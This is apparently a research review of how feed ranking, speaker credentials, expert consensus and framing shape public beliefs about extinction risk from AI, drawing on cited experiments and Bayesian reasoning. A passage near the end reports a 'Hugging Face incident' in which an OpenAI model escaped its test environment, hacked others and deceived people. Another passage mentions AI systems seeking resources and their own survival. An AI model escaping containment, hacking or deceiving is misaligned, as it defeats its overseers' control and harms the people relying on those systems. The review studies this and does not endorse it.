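The main reason to expect larger effects is that most people have less settled views on AI than on politics. In the X experiment, opinions about recent events changed but party loyalty didn't. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is less likely to change over short periods. Many people have hardly thought about extinction from AI, so their opinions about it should be easier to change.

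Unsettled opinions may also change back more easily. Someone who becomes more worried after one video could become less worried after the next, especially if the feed includes both warnings and mockery. Party loyalty gives people a reason to accept a whole set of opinions together. Someone who starts to follow a conservative activist will hear about crime, immigration and Ukraine from the same trusted source. Views on AI risk don't yet line up with party in the same way, so a feed may not push them consistently in one direction.

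AI also takes up much less of most feeds than politics does. About half the posts in the X experiment's ranked feeds were political, and ranking increased that share by 3.9 percentage points. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment saw an average of 158 posts a day. At that rate, a 3.9-point increase adds about 300 political posts over seven weeks. If 1 post in 500 concerned extinction from AI and ranking doubled that share, a user would see only about 15 extra posts in the same period. Each would need to be about 20 times as influential as an extra political post to have the same total effect.

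That comparison leaves out people with a strong interest in AI, whose feeds could contain far more than 1 such post in 500. It also treats every post alike, although one video from a former AI company employee might influence beliefs more than a hundred jokes about robots. Still, the comparison suggests that ranking probably has little effect on the average user's beliefs about AI in an ordinary month. The effect could be much larger in a week when a single warning goes viral.

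Feed ranking could also affect the four parts of a risk judgment (priority, worry, likelihood and severity) differently. Priority seems the most likely to change. Switching ranking on made people in the X experiment put more emphasis on inflation, immigration and crime, and AI has plenty of room to rise because few people name it as a top issue. Worry may rise while someone scrolls and fade soon afterward, as anger and sadness did in the reranking experiment. It is harder to predict how ranking would affect estimates of the likelihood of extinction, because participants in both experiments weren't asked how probable anything was. Perceived severity has less room to change, since most people already think extinction would be terrible.

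A reasonable guess is that switching from a chronological to a ranked feed for several weeks changes any of these parts of a typical user's beliefs about AI risk by an average of no more than 0.1 standard deviations, in either direction. If worry has a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale, that is at most 2 points. This estimate is slightly below the overall political effect on X. It could be too low if a large share of the feed is about AI, or if the user follows several new accounts that post about AI every day.

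Even a larger effect might barely show up in national polls. About 21% of US adults say they use X, according to a Pew Research Center figure quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, and only about a quarter of the active users in the 2023 experiment had ranking switched off at the start. If those proportions held today, and switching ranking on raised concern about AI by 5 points among users who had it off, national concern would rise by about a quarter of a point. Most users have had ranked feeds for years, so any effect on them is already part of current opinion.

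Comparing the two feeds also misses any effect of ranking on what people post. If alarming clips reach more people than calm explainers, creators will probably make more of those clips, and more will appear in chronological feeds too.

Researchers could test the effects on individual users without a platform's permission. They could use an extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues used to move AI warnings up some people's feeds and down others', and survey users with separate questions about how likely and how severe they think AI risks are, how much they worry about them, and how much priority the risks deserve. New tools may make this easier. DiResta and Kramer (2026) introduced MySky, a feed that lets users of the social network Bluesky see and change how it ranks posts, in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*.

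The experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, and about 6,300 to detect one half that size. Researchers found the effects of switching ranking on at X with roughly 600 people per group. The experiment should also survey participants again several weeks after their feeds return to normal, and check which accounts they have started to follow.

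## How credentials and insider status affect belief in a warning

When the engineer's video appears in a feed, viewers see a name, a job title and perhaps a badge beside the claim. Few can check for themselves whether AI could wipe out humanity, so they must rely partly on who is speaking. These credential signals come in several kinds that are easy to confuse.

Formal expertise means training and published research in the subject. Inside access means having seen things outsiders can't, such as unreleased models or internal test results. Fame means many people recognize the speaker. A platform badge, such as the blue tick on X, shows that an account has met the platform's conditions. Endorsement by colleagues means people who know the speaker's work publicly agree with the warning.

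Suppose a computer scientist who has won a major prize, a junior engineer at an AI company, and the host of a popular video channel all post the same warning.

| Signal | Prize-winning academic | Junior engineer | Video host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal expertise | High | Some | Usually none |
| Inside access | Usually little | Some, mostly to their own team's work | None |
| Fame | Mostly among researchers | None until a post goes viral | High |
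| Badge on X | Can buy one | Can buy one | Can buy one |
| Endorsement that would add most | Researchers who usually disagree with them | Senior staff who saw the same tests | Experts who have checked the video |

The academic may understand how AI systems learn without ever having used a company's newest model. The engineer may use that model every day but know little about what other teams have found. The host has a large audience because people enjoy the videos, which is weak evidence that the host understands AI.

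### How far a warning should move a belief

The value of a warning depends on how much more likely the speaker would be to give it if the danger were real than if it weren't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. A viewer can then update in odds form:

odds after the warning = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who gives a danger a 5% chance of being real puts the odds at 1 to 19. Suppose an academic who rarely makes public statements would issue a warning with probability 30% if the danger were real and 10% if it weren't. The warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds become 3 to 19 and the probability rises to about 14%. A host who needs a new video every week might post the same warning with probability 60% if the danger were real and 50% if it weren't. That warning is only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real, so the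 probability rises to about 6%.

The host could be completely honest and still provide almost no evidence that the warning is true. A degree or a job at an AI company strengthens that evidence only if it makes the person more likely to notice a real danger or less likely to raise a false alarm.

Silence is also evidence, although it rarely appears in a feed. If the academic had studied the question and given no warning, the ratio would be 70% to 90%, and a 5% belief should fall to about 4%.

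This matters most for the engineer, because viewers hear from the one employee who spoke up and not the hundreds who didn't. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees who decide independently whether to speak, and each has a 0.6% chance of publicly warning if the danger is real and a 0.2% chance if it isn't. A warning from any particular employee is then three times as likely if the danger is real. But the chance that at least one employee warns is 99.8% if the danger is real and 86.5% if it isn't, which is only 1.15 times as likely. A viewer who learns only that someone at the company has warned should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 5% to 5.7%. Knowing how many employees agree would be more useful.

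### What experiments show about expert speakers

People react to expertise less than the theory might suggest. *The effect of source expertise on the persuasiveness and sharing* (Simmonds, Ransom and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of health claims on social media. It combined 16 comparisons from experiments, most of which kept the message the same and changed only the apparent source. Experts were more persuasive by 0.20 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.39. The effect did not differ reliably between individual experts, such as doctors, and organizations.

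The experiments behind this average differ widely in their results. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the spread that Simmonds and colleagues estimated, experts would be less persuasive than ordinary users in roughly three out of ten comparable settings. In one TikTok experiment in the review, with 873 Americans, medical experts were more persuasive than ordinary users about COVID-19 vaccines and fertility. In another, 956 Americans who saw a video about depression and suicide rated a smartly dressed speaker who identified as a clinical psychologist as less credible than a casually dressed speaker in a bedroom. The video host may therefore have an advantage over the academic on the host's own platform.

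A low follower count can also undermine a credential. In an experiment with only 63 participants, a doctor's tweets were more persuasive than an ordinary user's when the account had many followers, but less persuasive when it had few. The engineer, who may have 40 followers, could face the same problem. But two larger experiments did not find that the effect of expertise depended on how many likes a post had.

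Simmonds and colleagues suggest that people either pay little attention to expertise online or distrust the signs of it. Displaying a job title more prominently would help if viewers hadn't noticed it, but would do little if they thought it was fake.

Expertise doesn't reliably help a claim spread either. Out of 17 comparisons in the review, people shared experts' posts more in seven and ordinary users' posts more in four, with no clear difference in the other six.

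In the best available test on AI, changing the speaker also had very little effect on people's views. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed US adults a short positive or negative text about AI's effects on the environment, from either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. In all, 2,142 people rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100.

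| Message | Change when a scientist gave it | Change when a news outlet gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messages had a large effect, but it hardly mattered who delivered them. Of the many other outcomes, the speaker clearly affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges, which could easily be a fluke. However, the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions drew on scientific authority. The experiment can't show what would happen if a video host made the claim without research behind it. Energy use is also a more familiar problem than human extinction, and people may care more about the source when a claim sounds far-fetched.

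*Data for "Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?"* (Zhang, 2026) describes a more direct test, run in April 2026, in which 635 Chinese adults saw a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post appeared to come from scientists, an AI company, the government, traditional media, a science influencer or an AI system. The published description covers the design and the data but not the results. With about 106 people per source, the experiment would probably miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two sources.

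These small effects contrast with what people tell pollsters. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults, found that university researchers were among the sources people trusted most for guidance on AI safety, though one in five trusted nobody. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published the survey. Adults who knew least about AI's abilities trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers. People may sincerely prefer academics when a pollster lists the options, but forget to look for a university affiliation while scrolling.

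Trust in scientists also depends on their field. Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that US adults viewed AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they doubted AI scientists' prudence. A warning might ease that doubt by showing that the speaker takes the danger seriously, or reinforce it if viewers wonder why the speaker helped build the technology.

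### What a badge adds

Until late 2022, a blue tick on Twitter meant that the company had checked a notable person's identity documents. Under Elon Musk, the company began selling the tick by monthly subscription to almost anyone with a phone number. *Account Verification on Social Media* (2023) reports that more than half of US respondents misunderstood what an account needed to get a blue tick.

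Powers, Gravel and colleagues (2024), in *I can say I'm John Travolta . . . but I'm not John Travolta*, tested whether the rules for awarding a verification badge affect belief. They showed 1,600 Americans two contradictory posts, both from accounts that claimed authority on the subject, and asked which was more likely to be right. Participants then read a hypothetical verification policy and judged the posts again. Participants found the verified account's post more credible if the policy required government identification and covered only notable people. Requiring payment made no difference, though participants strongly disliked the idea of paid badges.

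Before reading a verification policy, participants judged Twitter and Facebook posts about equally credible, even though Facebook still checked identity documents and Twitter didn't. They seemed to consider the rules only when the researchers showed them the rules. Many people may not even notice a verification tick. In the trial reported in Ofcom's *User ID verification* (2025), fewer than half the participants noticed it. The tick made little difference to how participants treated general posts, but they were more likely to follow verified accounts that posted about politics.

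A badge could instead verify a person's profession. Geels, Graßl and colleagues tested this in *Virtual lab coats* (2024), which reports two experiments with 525 and 590 participants. People's first reactions to the credentials followed no clear pattern. After the researchers explained what the credentials meant, participants found posts with a verified credential more credible, even when the credential was unrelated to the post's subject. Viewers might make the same mistake by deferring to our prize-winning academic on AI even if the prize were for chemistry.

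Approval from other people may carry more weight than formal experience. *Neurocognitive mechanisms of source credibility* describes an experiment in which doctors judged whether medical claims were true. Patients' ratings affected the doctors' persuasiveness more than their years of work did, though patients can't easily tell whether a doctor is right. An AI researcher's endorsement of a colleague's warning should be better evidence, provided that the endorser has formed an independent opinion.

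### Why many warnings can amount to one

If three more engineers at the company repeat the first engineer's warning, how much they strengthen the case depends on how they reached their conclusions. A viewer may feel that the case has become four times as strong.

Likelihood ratios from several warnings can be multiplied only if the warnings are conditionally independent. That is, once we know whether the danger is real, learning that one engineer warned doesn't help us predict whether another would. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) states the same condition for combining the answers of several AI systems.

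The table starts from a 5% belief and gives the first warning a ratio of 3.

| Number of warnings | All independent | Each later warning has a ratio of 1.2 | Later warnings only repeat the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 | 32% | 16% | 14% |
| 3 | 59% | 19% | 14% |
| 4 | 81% | 21% | 14% |

People in the same professional circle are unlikely to form their views independently. Engineers at an AI company may have seen the same internal tests, read the same forecasts and discussed both with one another. Some probably joined the company because they already worried about AI. If they all rely on a forecast that is wrong, they will all be wrong. The same applies to skeptics who trained in the same department and repeat one another's reasons for dismissing the danger.

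Colleagues' endorsements still make it less likely that the first engineer invented the story or misread a test, so later warnings have a ratio slightly above 1 in the middle column. A warning from the academic would probably add more than one from a fifth engineer, because the academic works elsewhere and may have reached the conclusion by a different route. If the host only interviewed the engineer, the host's video adds almost nothing.

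*Here's Your Evidence* (2024) describes an "illusion of consensus," in which people give a claim the same weight whether many reports trace back to one original source or to several. According to *Adherence to Misinformation on Social Media Through Socio-Cognitive and Group-Based Processes* (2022), this happens even when researchers tell people to pay attention to which sources the reports cite. People can therefore mistake ten clips about one resignation for ten separate pieces of evidence.

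### Do insiders gain from frightening people?

Some critics argue that AI companies benefit when their employees call the technology dangerous. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a communication professor, points out that companies seeking enormous investments need to persuade people that their product is very powerful. Someone who believes AI could end civilization will likely also believe it can handle routine work such as answering emails. Serazio thinks a sincere warning can still work as advertising, whether or not the speaker intended it to.

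Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets executives avoid questions about harms that already exist. She finds it suspicious that their warnings came as opposition to data centers was growing. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiment, extinction narratives didn't reduce concern about current harms, which is some evidence that such talk doesn't distract ordinary readers. But politicians and journalists have limited time and could still be distracted.

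The self-interest objection is that executives would warn about extinction whether or not the danger was real. If so, the likelihood ratio of their warning is close to 1, and someone who gave the danger a 5% chance of being real before hearing it should still give it about 5%. The objection is no reason to lower that estimate to 1%, or to conclude that the danger must be fake because the warning is good marketing.

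People are harder to persuade when they doubt a speaker's motives. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which Americans talked with ChatGPT about mistaken beliefs they held. Short messages implying that ChatGPT favored the other political party reduced the correction of those beliefs by 28%. Viewers may react differently to an engineer whose face they can see and whose career is at risk.

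People who make this objection also have to explain why AI companies would behave so differently from other industries. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* notes that tobacco companies spent decades casting doubt on evidence that smoking is harmful. Airlines don't advertise that their planes might crash. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell in the days around the September 2026 warnings, which is some evidence against the idea that fear attracts investors, although share prices fall for many reasons. A company might still gain in the long run if the warnings led to rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

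The usual reply is that some insiders give up a lot to speak. Jacob Coxon, who gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt." His resignation is a costly signal, an act that makes a claim more believable because someone who didn't mean it would be unlikely to make the same sacrifice. Suppose 20% of engineers who sincerely believed the warning would resign over it, but only 2% of those who didn't believe it would resign for attention. A resignation would then raise the odds that an engineer is sincere tenfold.

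Quitting to give a warning adds to its credibility only if the person ends up worse off overall than if they had stayed quiet. An engineer who has already sold millions of dollars in shares may lose very little by leaving, and a former employee can also gain an audience, a book deal or a job at a safety nonprofit.

Even certainty that an insider sincerely believes a warning may be only weak evidence that the danger is real. Suppose engineers at the company would have a 60% chance of believing in the danger if it were real and a 40% chance if it weren't, perhaps because worried people tend to take these jobs. Knowing for certain that one of them believes it then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, which raises a reader's belief from 5% to about 7%. A larger sacrifice by the engineer can't raise it further unless it also shows that the engineer has better evidence.

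In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Newport accepts that the warning is sincere but rejects its conclusion. He quotes senior colleagues who publicly agreed with Coxon, and he suspects that a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence drives the companies. But he doesn't think that agents built on language models could become superintelligent and threaten humanity's existence on their own.

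The self-interest objection doesn't explain the people who make a real sacrifice to leave, or the academics with no shares who give similar warnings. The costly-signal reply doesn't explain why the speaker's belief should be correct, or why colleagues who say they agree keep their jobs. Those colleagues may think they can make the technology safer from inside, or may find the danger less convincing than their posts imply.

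### When experts agree, and when they don't

A campaigner could avoid relying on any single speaker by telling people what share of experts agree. Climate researchers have tested this extensively. *The gateway (mis)belief model* sets out the theory that people who learn that scientists agree become more convinced and more worried, and then support public action more.

*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a control group did not.

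| Outcome | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | No direct effect |

People accepted the figure but barely changed their own views, and the small rise in worry could be due to chance. Adding that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis didn't help.

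The message that 97% of climate scientists agree humans are causing global warming had a larger effect on people who hadn't heard it before. A similar message about AI might therefore be more effective, since fewer people know what AI researchers think. But there is no comparable figure that anyone could honestly cite about extinction from AI.

AI experts come closest to agreeing that AI risk deserves attention. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But the experts divided into those who mostly saw AI as a tool people can control and those who saw it as an agent that might escape control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence," the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources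 and their own survival.

The experts who were least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety ideas. Unfamiliarity may make experts less concerned, or people who already worry about AI may read more about it. The second explanation looks stronger because reading safety articles during the survey changed the experts' views only slightly.

Numerical estimates attract more attention but are harder to interpret. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers led to headlines about a 5% chance of extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the survey may have been biased toward alarm. The survey also predates several generations of AI models, so it can't show what researchers believe now.

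The June 2026 study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is more recent, but it surveyed experts on which risks matter most, not on whether extinction is likely. It also used the Delphi method, in which experts see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. This helps them notice things they missed but makes their final answers less independent.

Viewers can still learn something when experts disagree, but equally reliable opinions on opposite sides cancel out. If the academic's warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 and a colleague's equally reliable dismissal has a ratio of 1/3, a 5% belief stays at 5%. Someone who sees only one of the two should expect that the other exists, because in a divided field a ranking system can always promote a well-qualified person on either side.

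Expert disagreement also doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. If half of a group of equally credible experts put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 20%, their average is 10.5%, and viewers who can't decide between the two camps might reasonably settle on an estimate near that. They could do better by finding out which premise the experts dispute. Newport and the Anthropic employees disagree partly about whether language models can lead to superintelligence, and evidence on that question would be more useful than another list of signatories.

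Many people may respond to a warning's severity rather than its source. *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two experiments with 599 people in China. When a government warning and an AI-generated one conflicted, people tended to follow the one with the higher danger level, partly because they anticipated regret if they ignored it. But sheltering from a storm takes one afternoon, and it is much less obvious what an individual should do about a warning of extinction.

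Viewers' conclusions also depend on which experts they come across. Tina Law, a sociologist at UC Davis, is studying more than 50,000 YouTube videos about AI posted between 2019 and 2025. She is examining what information the videos contain, how they explain AI, whom people view as AI "experts," and how users interact with those experts. Law plans to analyze images, transcripts and comments. She and a research assistant are labeling a small sample by hand to help software classify the rest.

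In preliminary results, Law has found that the videos range from lessons on machine learning to advice on starting an AI business. Some are entirely AI-generated, and others come from companies that develop AI, including Google. Law sees a possible conflict of interest if the companies' videos influence whether the public thinks AI needs regulation. She hasn't yet reported how often academics, company employees or popular hosts appear as the experts, or how many of the videos discuss extinction.

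## What AI risk messages do to beliefs in experiments

The experiment on AI and the environment suggests that the content of a warning may matter more than the speaker. Researchers have also tested warnings about extinction, though mostly in text rather than video.

### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran the largest tests, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Their three survey experiments in 2024 included 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

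One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' material would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, a given outcome. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question may mix likelihood with impact, so they added separate questions about the chance of the outcome within ten years ("likelihood") and how significant it would be if it occurred ("impact").

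| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
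| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

The last column adjusts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without an adjustment, three or four would probably look significant by chance.

The warnings raised existential concern slightly. A rise of 0.25 or 0.28 on a scale from 1 to 5 is 6% or 7% of the range. If individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.2, the effect would be a little over 0.2 standard deviations. On the ten-point scale, the rise was about 3% of the range and could be due to chance.

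Only the 0.42-point fall in the second experiment suggests that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. The third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise, and its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the study as an example of a general rule that worries about AI add up rather than compete. The first experiment fits that rule, since the extinction headlines also raised concern about immediate harms, but in the third experiment the increase was smaller and no longer reliable.

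It is less clear which part of people's risk judgments changed. The most reliable effect was on the capability question, which mixes likelihood and severity. In their article, Hoes and Gilardi graph each group's separate ratings for existential risks but don't report how much the warnings changed them. They also measured support for AI policies and whether people signed a petition, but don't report those results in the article.

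Participants rated existential harms as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. This is odd, because human extinction would be far worse than biased hiring software. Perhaps participants had already rated immediate harms so highly that the scale left little room for anything worse. Because the impact ratings were so similar, the headline of the University of Zurich's press release for the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, reflects how likely people thought the risks were rather than how severe.

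### Longer readings

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks," changes people's opinions. They found little sign that it does. They also gave 97 Americans a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI, and asked them questions before and after they read it.

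Afterward, they viewed AI's effect on society less positively and were less confident that testing could make AI safe. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors don't measure how large the changes were. The result was inconclusive for fear of losing control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

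The finding on safety testing is weaker than its Bayes factor suggests. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and all participants got the two sets in the same order. If the second set tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would have appeared to fall regardless of what people read. The question about AI's effect on society doesn't have this problem.

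Experts' beliefs may be harder to change. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, the survey of 111 AI experts from the previous section, randomly assigned participants one of four readings. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The readings had only slight effects. But with about 28 experts per reading, the survey would reliably detect only differences of about 0.75 standard deviations or more, far larger than the effects Hoes and Gilardi found.

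Evidence on video is even thinner. An early set of before-and-after tests, reported in *AI x risk in the news*, used real news items about extinction from AI. Awareness rose by 52% after an item from The Economist and by about 30% after items from Fox News, whether those were videos or articles. That gives no sign that video works better, but the comparison covers only one outlet.

### The Harvard event

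A live talk can hold people's attention much longer than a few headlines. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about extinction from AI. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, for about 35 minutes and took audience questions.

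The two men surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They asked respondents to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

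| Prior familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 points |

The total includes one person who had heard nothing about the topic. The groups started with similar estimates, so newcomers' estimates didn't rise more just because they started lower. The apparent fall among experts comes from only two people. The survey asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people whom Soares persuaded may have decided in hindsight that they hadn't known much.

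People who choose to spend an evening hearing why AI might kill everyone aren't typical. Even before the talk, this audience's average estimate was about twice the 26% that Rethink Priorities found among US adults in 2023, although the two surveys worded the question differently. We can't tell from this event whether people who come across the same arguments while scrolling would be more skeptical or would change their minds more, as newcomers at Harvard did.

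The surveys also had no control group. Answers can change when people are asked the same question twice in an evening, and some attendees may have felt they should agree with the speaker. If the organizers had randomly sent half the audience to hear a skeptic instead, they could have estimated how much difference Soares's arguments made. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left early because they weren't convinced. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who took the first survey would be about 4 points, not 6.

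Neither the Harvard survey nor the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Hou and colleagues measured whether the changes lasted days or weeks. A new belief about what AI can do may last longer than the short-lived moods in the X reranking experiment, but that is a guess. For now, a reasonable estimate is that one written warning raises a typical reader's sense of the danger by about 0.2 standard deviations right after reading, and by less a week later. A few dismissive comments might cancel the immediate effect.

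### The case against leading with extinction

A warning can change what people believe without getting them to do anything about it. In Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the concern is action: petitions, calls to politicians and enough public pressure to get AI regulated. They argue that extinction messages haven't produced this pressure, and they give three psychological reasons:

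- People avoid reminders of their own death and may defend themselves by dismissing the message.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic.
- People engage more with things that relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children instead of extinction. They point out that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after prominent warnings, while searches for AI regulation rose when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. They hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks.

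An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Overall, participants found messages about jobs most compelling, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk least compelling. Existential risk did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six themes.

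This method shows which messages people prefer, but not whether any of them work. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to call one the least compelling. Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt reality, accounted for most of the mental health theme's poor score. Better-written extinction messages might also have scored higher.

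The history of nuclear weapons is also evidence against part of the psychological argument. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion. They explain that nuclear war felt real because people knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That supports their point about personal experience. But the film's influence suggests that fear of death alone isn't much of a barrier, since a film about nuclear war reminds people of death at least as much as an AI warning does.

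### Belief and action

The experiments on beliefs don't show the defensive reaction that Trippenbach and colleagues describe. Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines made people see AI as more dangerous, and none of the Harvard newcomers lowered their estimates. But people in these studies had agreed to read or listen, while someone on a platform who wants to avoid thinking about death can scroll past the engineer's video. These studies wouldn't detect that kind of avoidance.

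The best test so far of people's willingness to act seems to support Trippenbach and colleagues. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a preregistered experiment from March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a UK research organization. The researchers randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act. On this measure, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

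These scores are hard to interpret. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the results. If they did, the gap between 14 and 100 could represent a large or small difference in willingness. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the Lab planned to measure real actions such as signing a petition. According to the post, more than a quarter of participants signed one, but that figure covers everyone in the experiment, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often.

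The post is also an unreliable guide to public opinion. It reports that a survey by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues cite the foundation's survey as showing that concern was steady at around 60%. The post also contrasts the roughly 300 people at a London protest about extinction with the more than 1,800 who signed a petition against a Pennsylvania data center, though signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest.

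Even so, extinction messages came last in both the British experiment and the US message test, which used different methods. Messages about jobs came first in the US test, which had no environmental messages, but scored well below environmental messages in Britain. The evidence that extinction is a poor way to recruit campaigners is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

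Extinction messages may do badly because they are usually abstract, not because the danger is catastrophic. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an older study in which the most compelling story was about an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In these focus groups, participants recorded their reactions as they heard a message about AI risk. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, the script described the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception.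 Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that a real example had made catastrophic risks plausible.

These focus groups can suggest an explanation but can't confirm it, because there was no control group and Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds, including an open acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. If the explanation is right, though, campaigners can talk about catastrophe and still be concrete.

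Support for regulation may not depend on believing in catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported all six policies that Engagious tested, including government safety tests and a "kill switch," whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. An extinction warning might therefore do little to help a campaign for a testing law. Making AI a higher priority for voters is a separate problem, and the strong agreement at Harvard doesn't show that a warning can do it, because attendees didn't have to rank AI against anything else.

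### Why some Americans rejected the 2023 statement

A message can raise concern about AI without answering a particular reader's main objection. The best list of those objections is from 2023, when AI was much less capable. Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why, for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Researchers then sorted the answers of the 342 who disagreed into categories, and one answer could fit several.

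| Reason for disagreeing in 2023 | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

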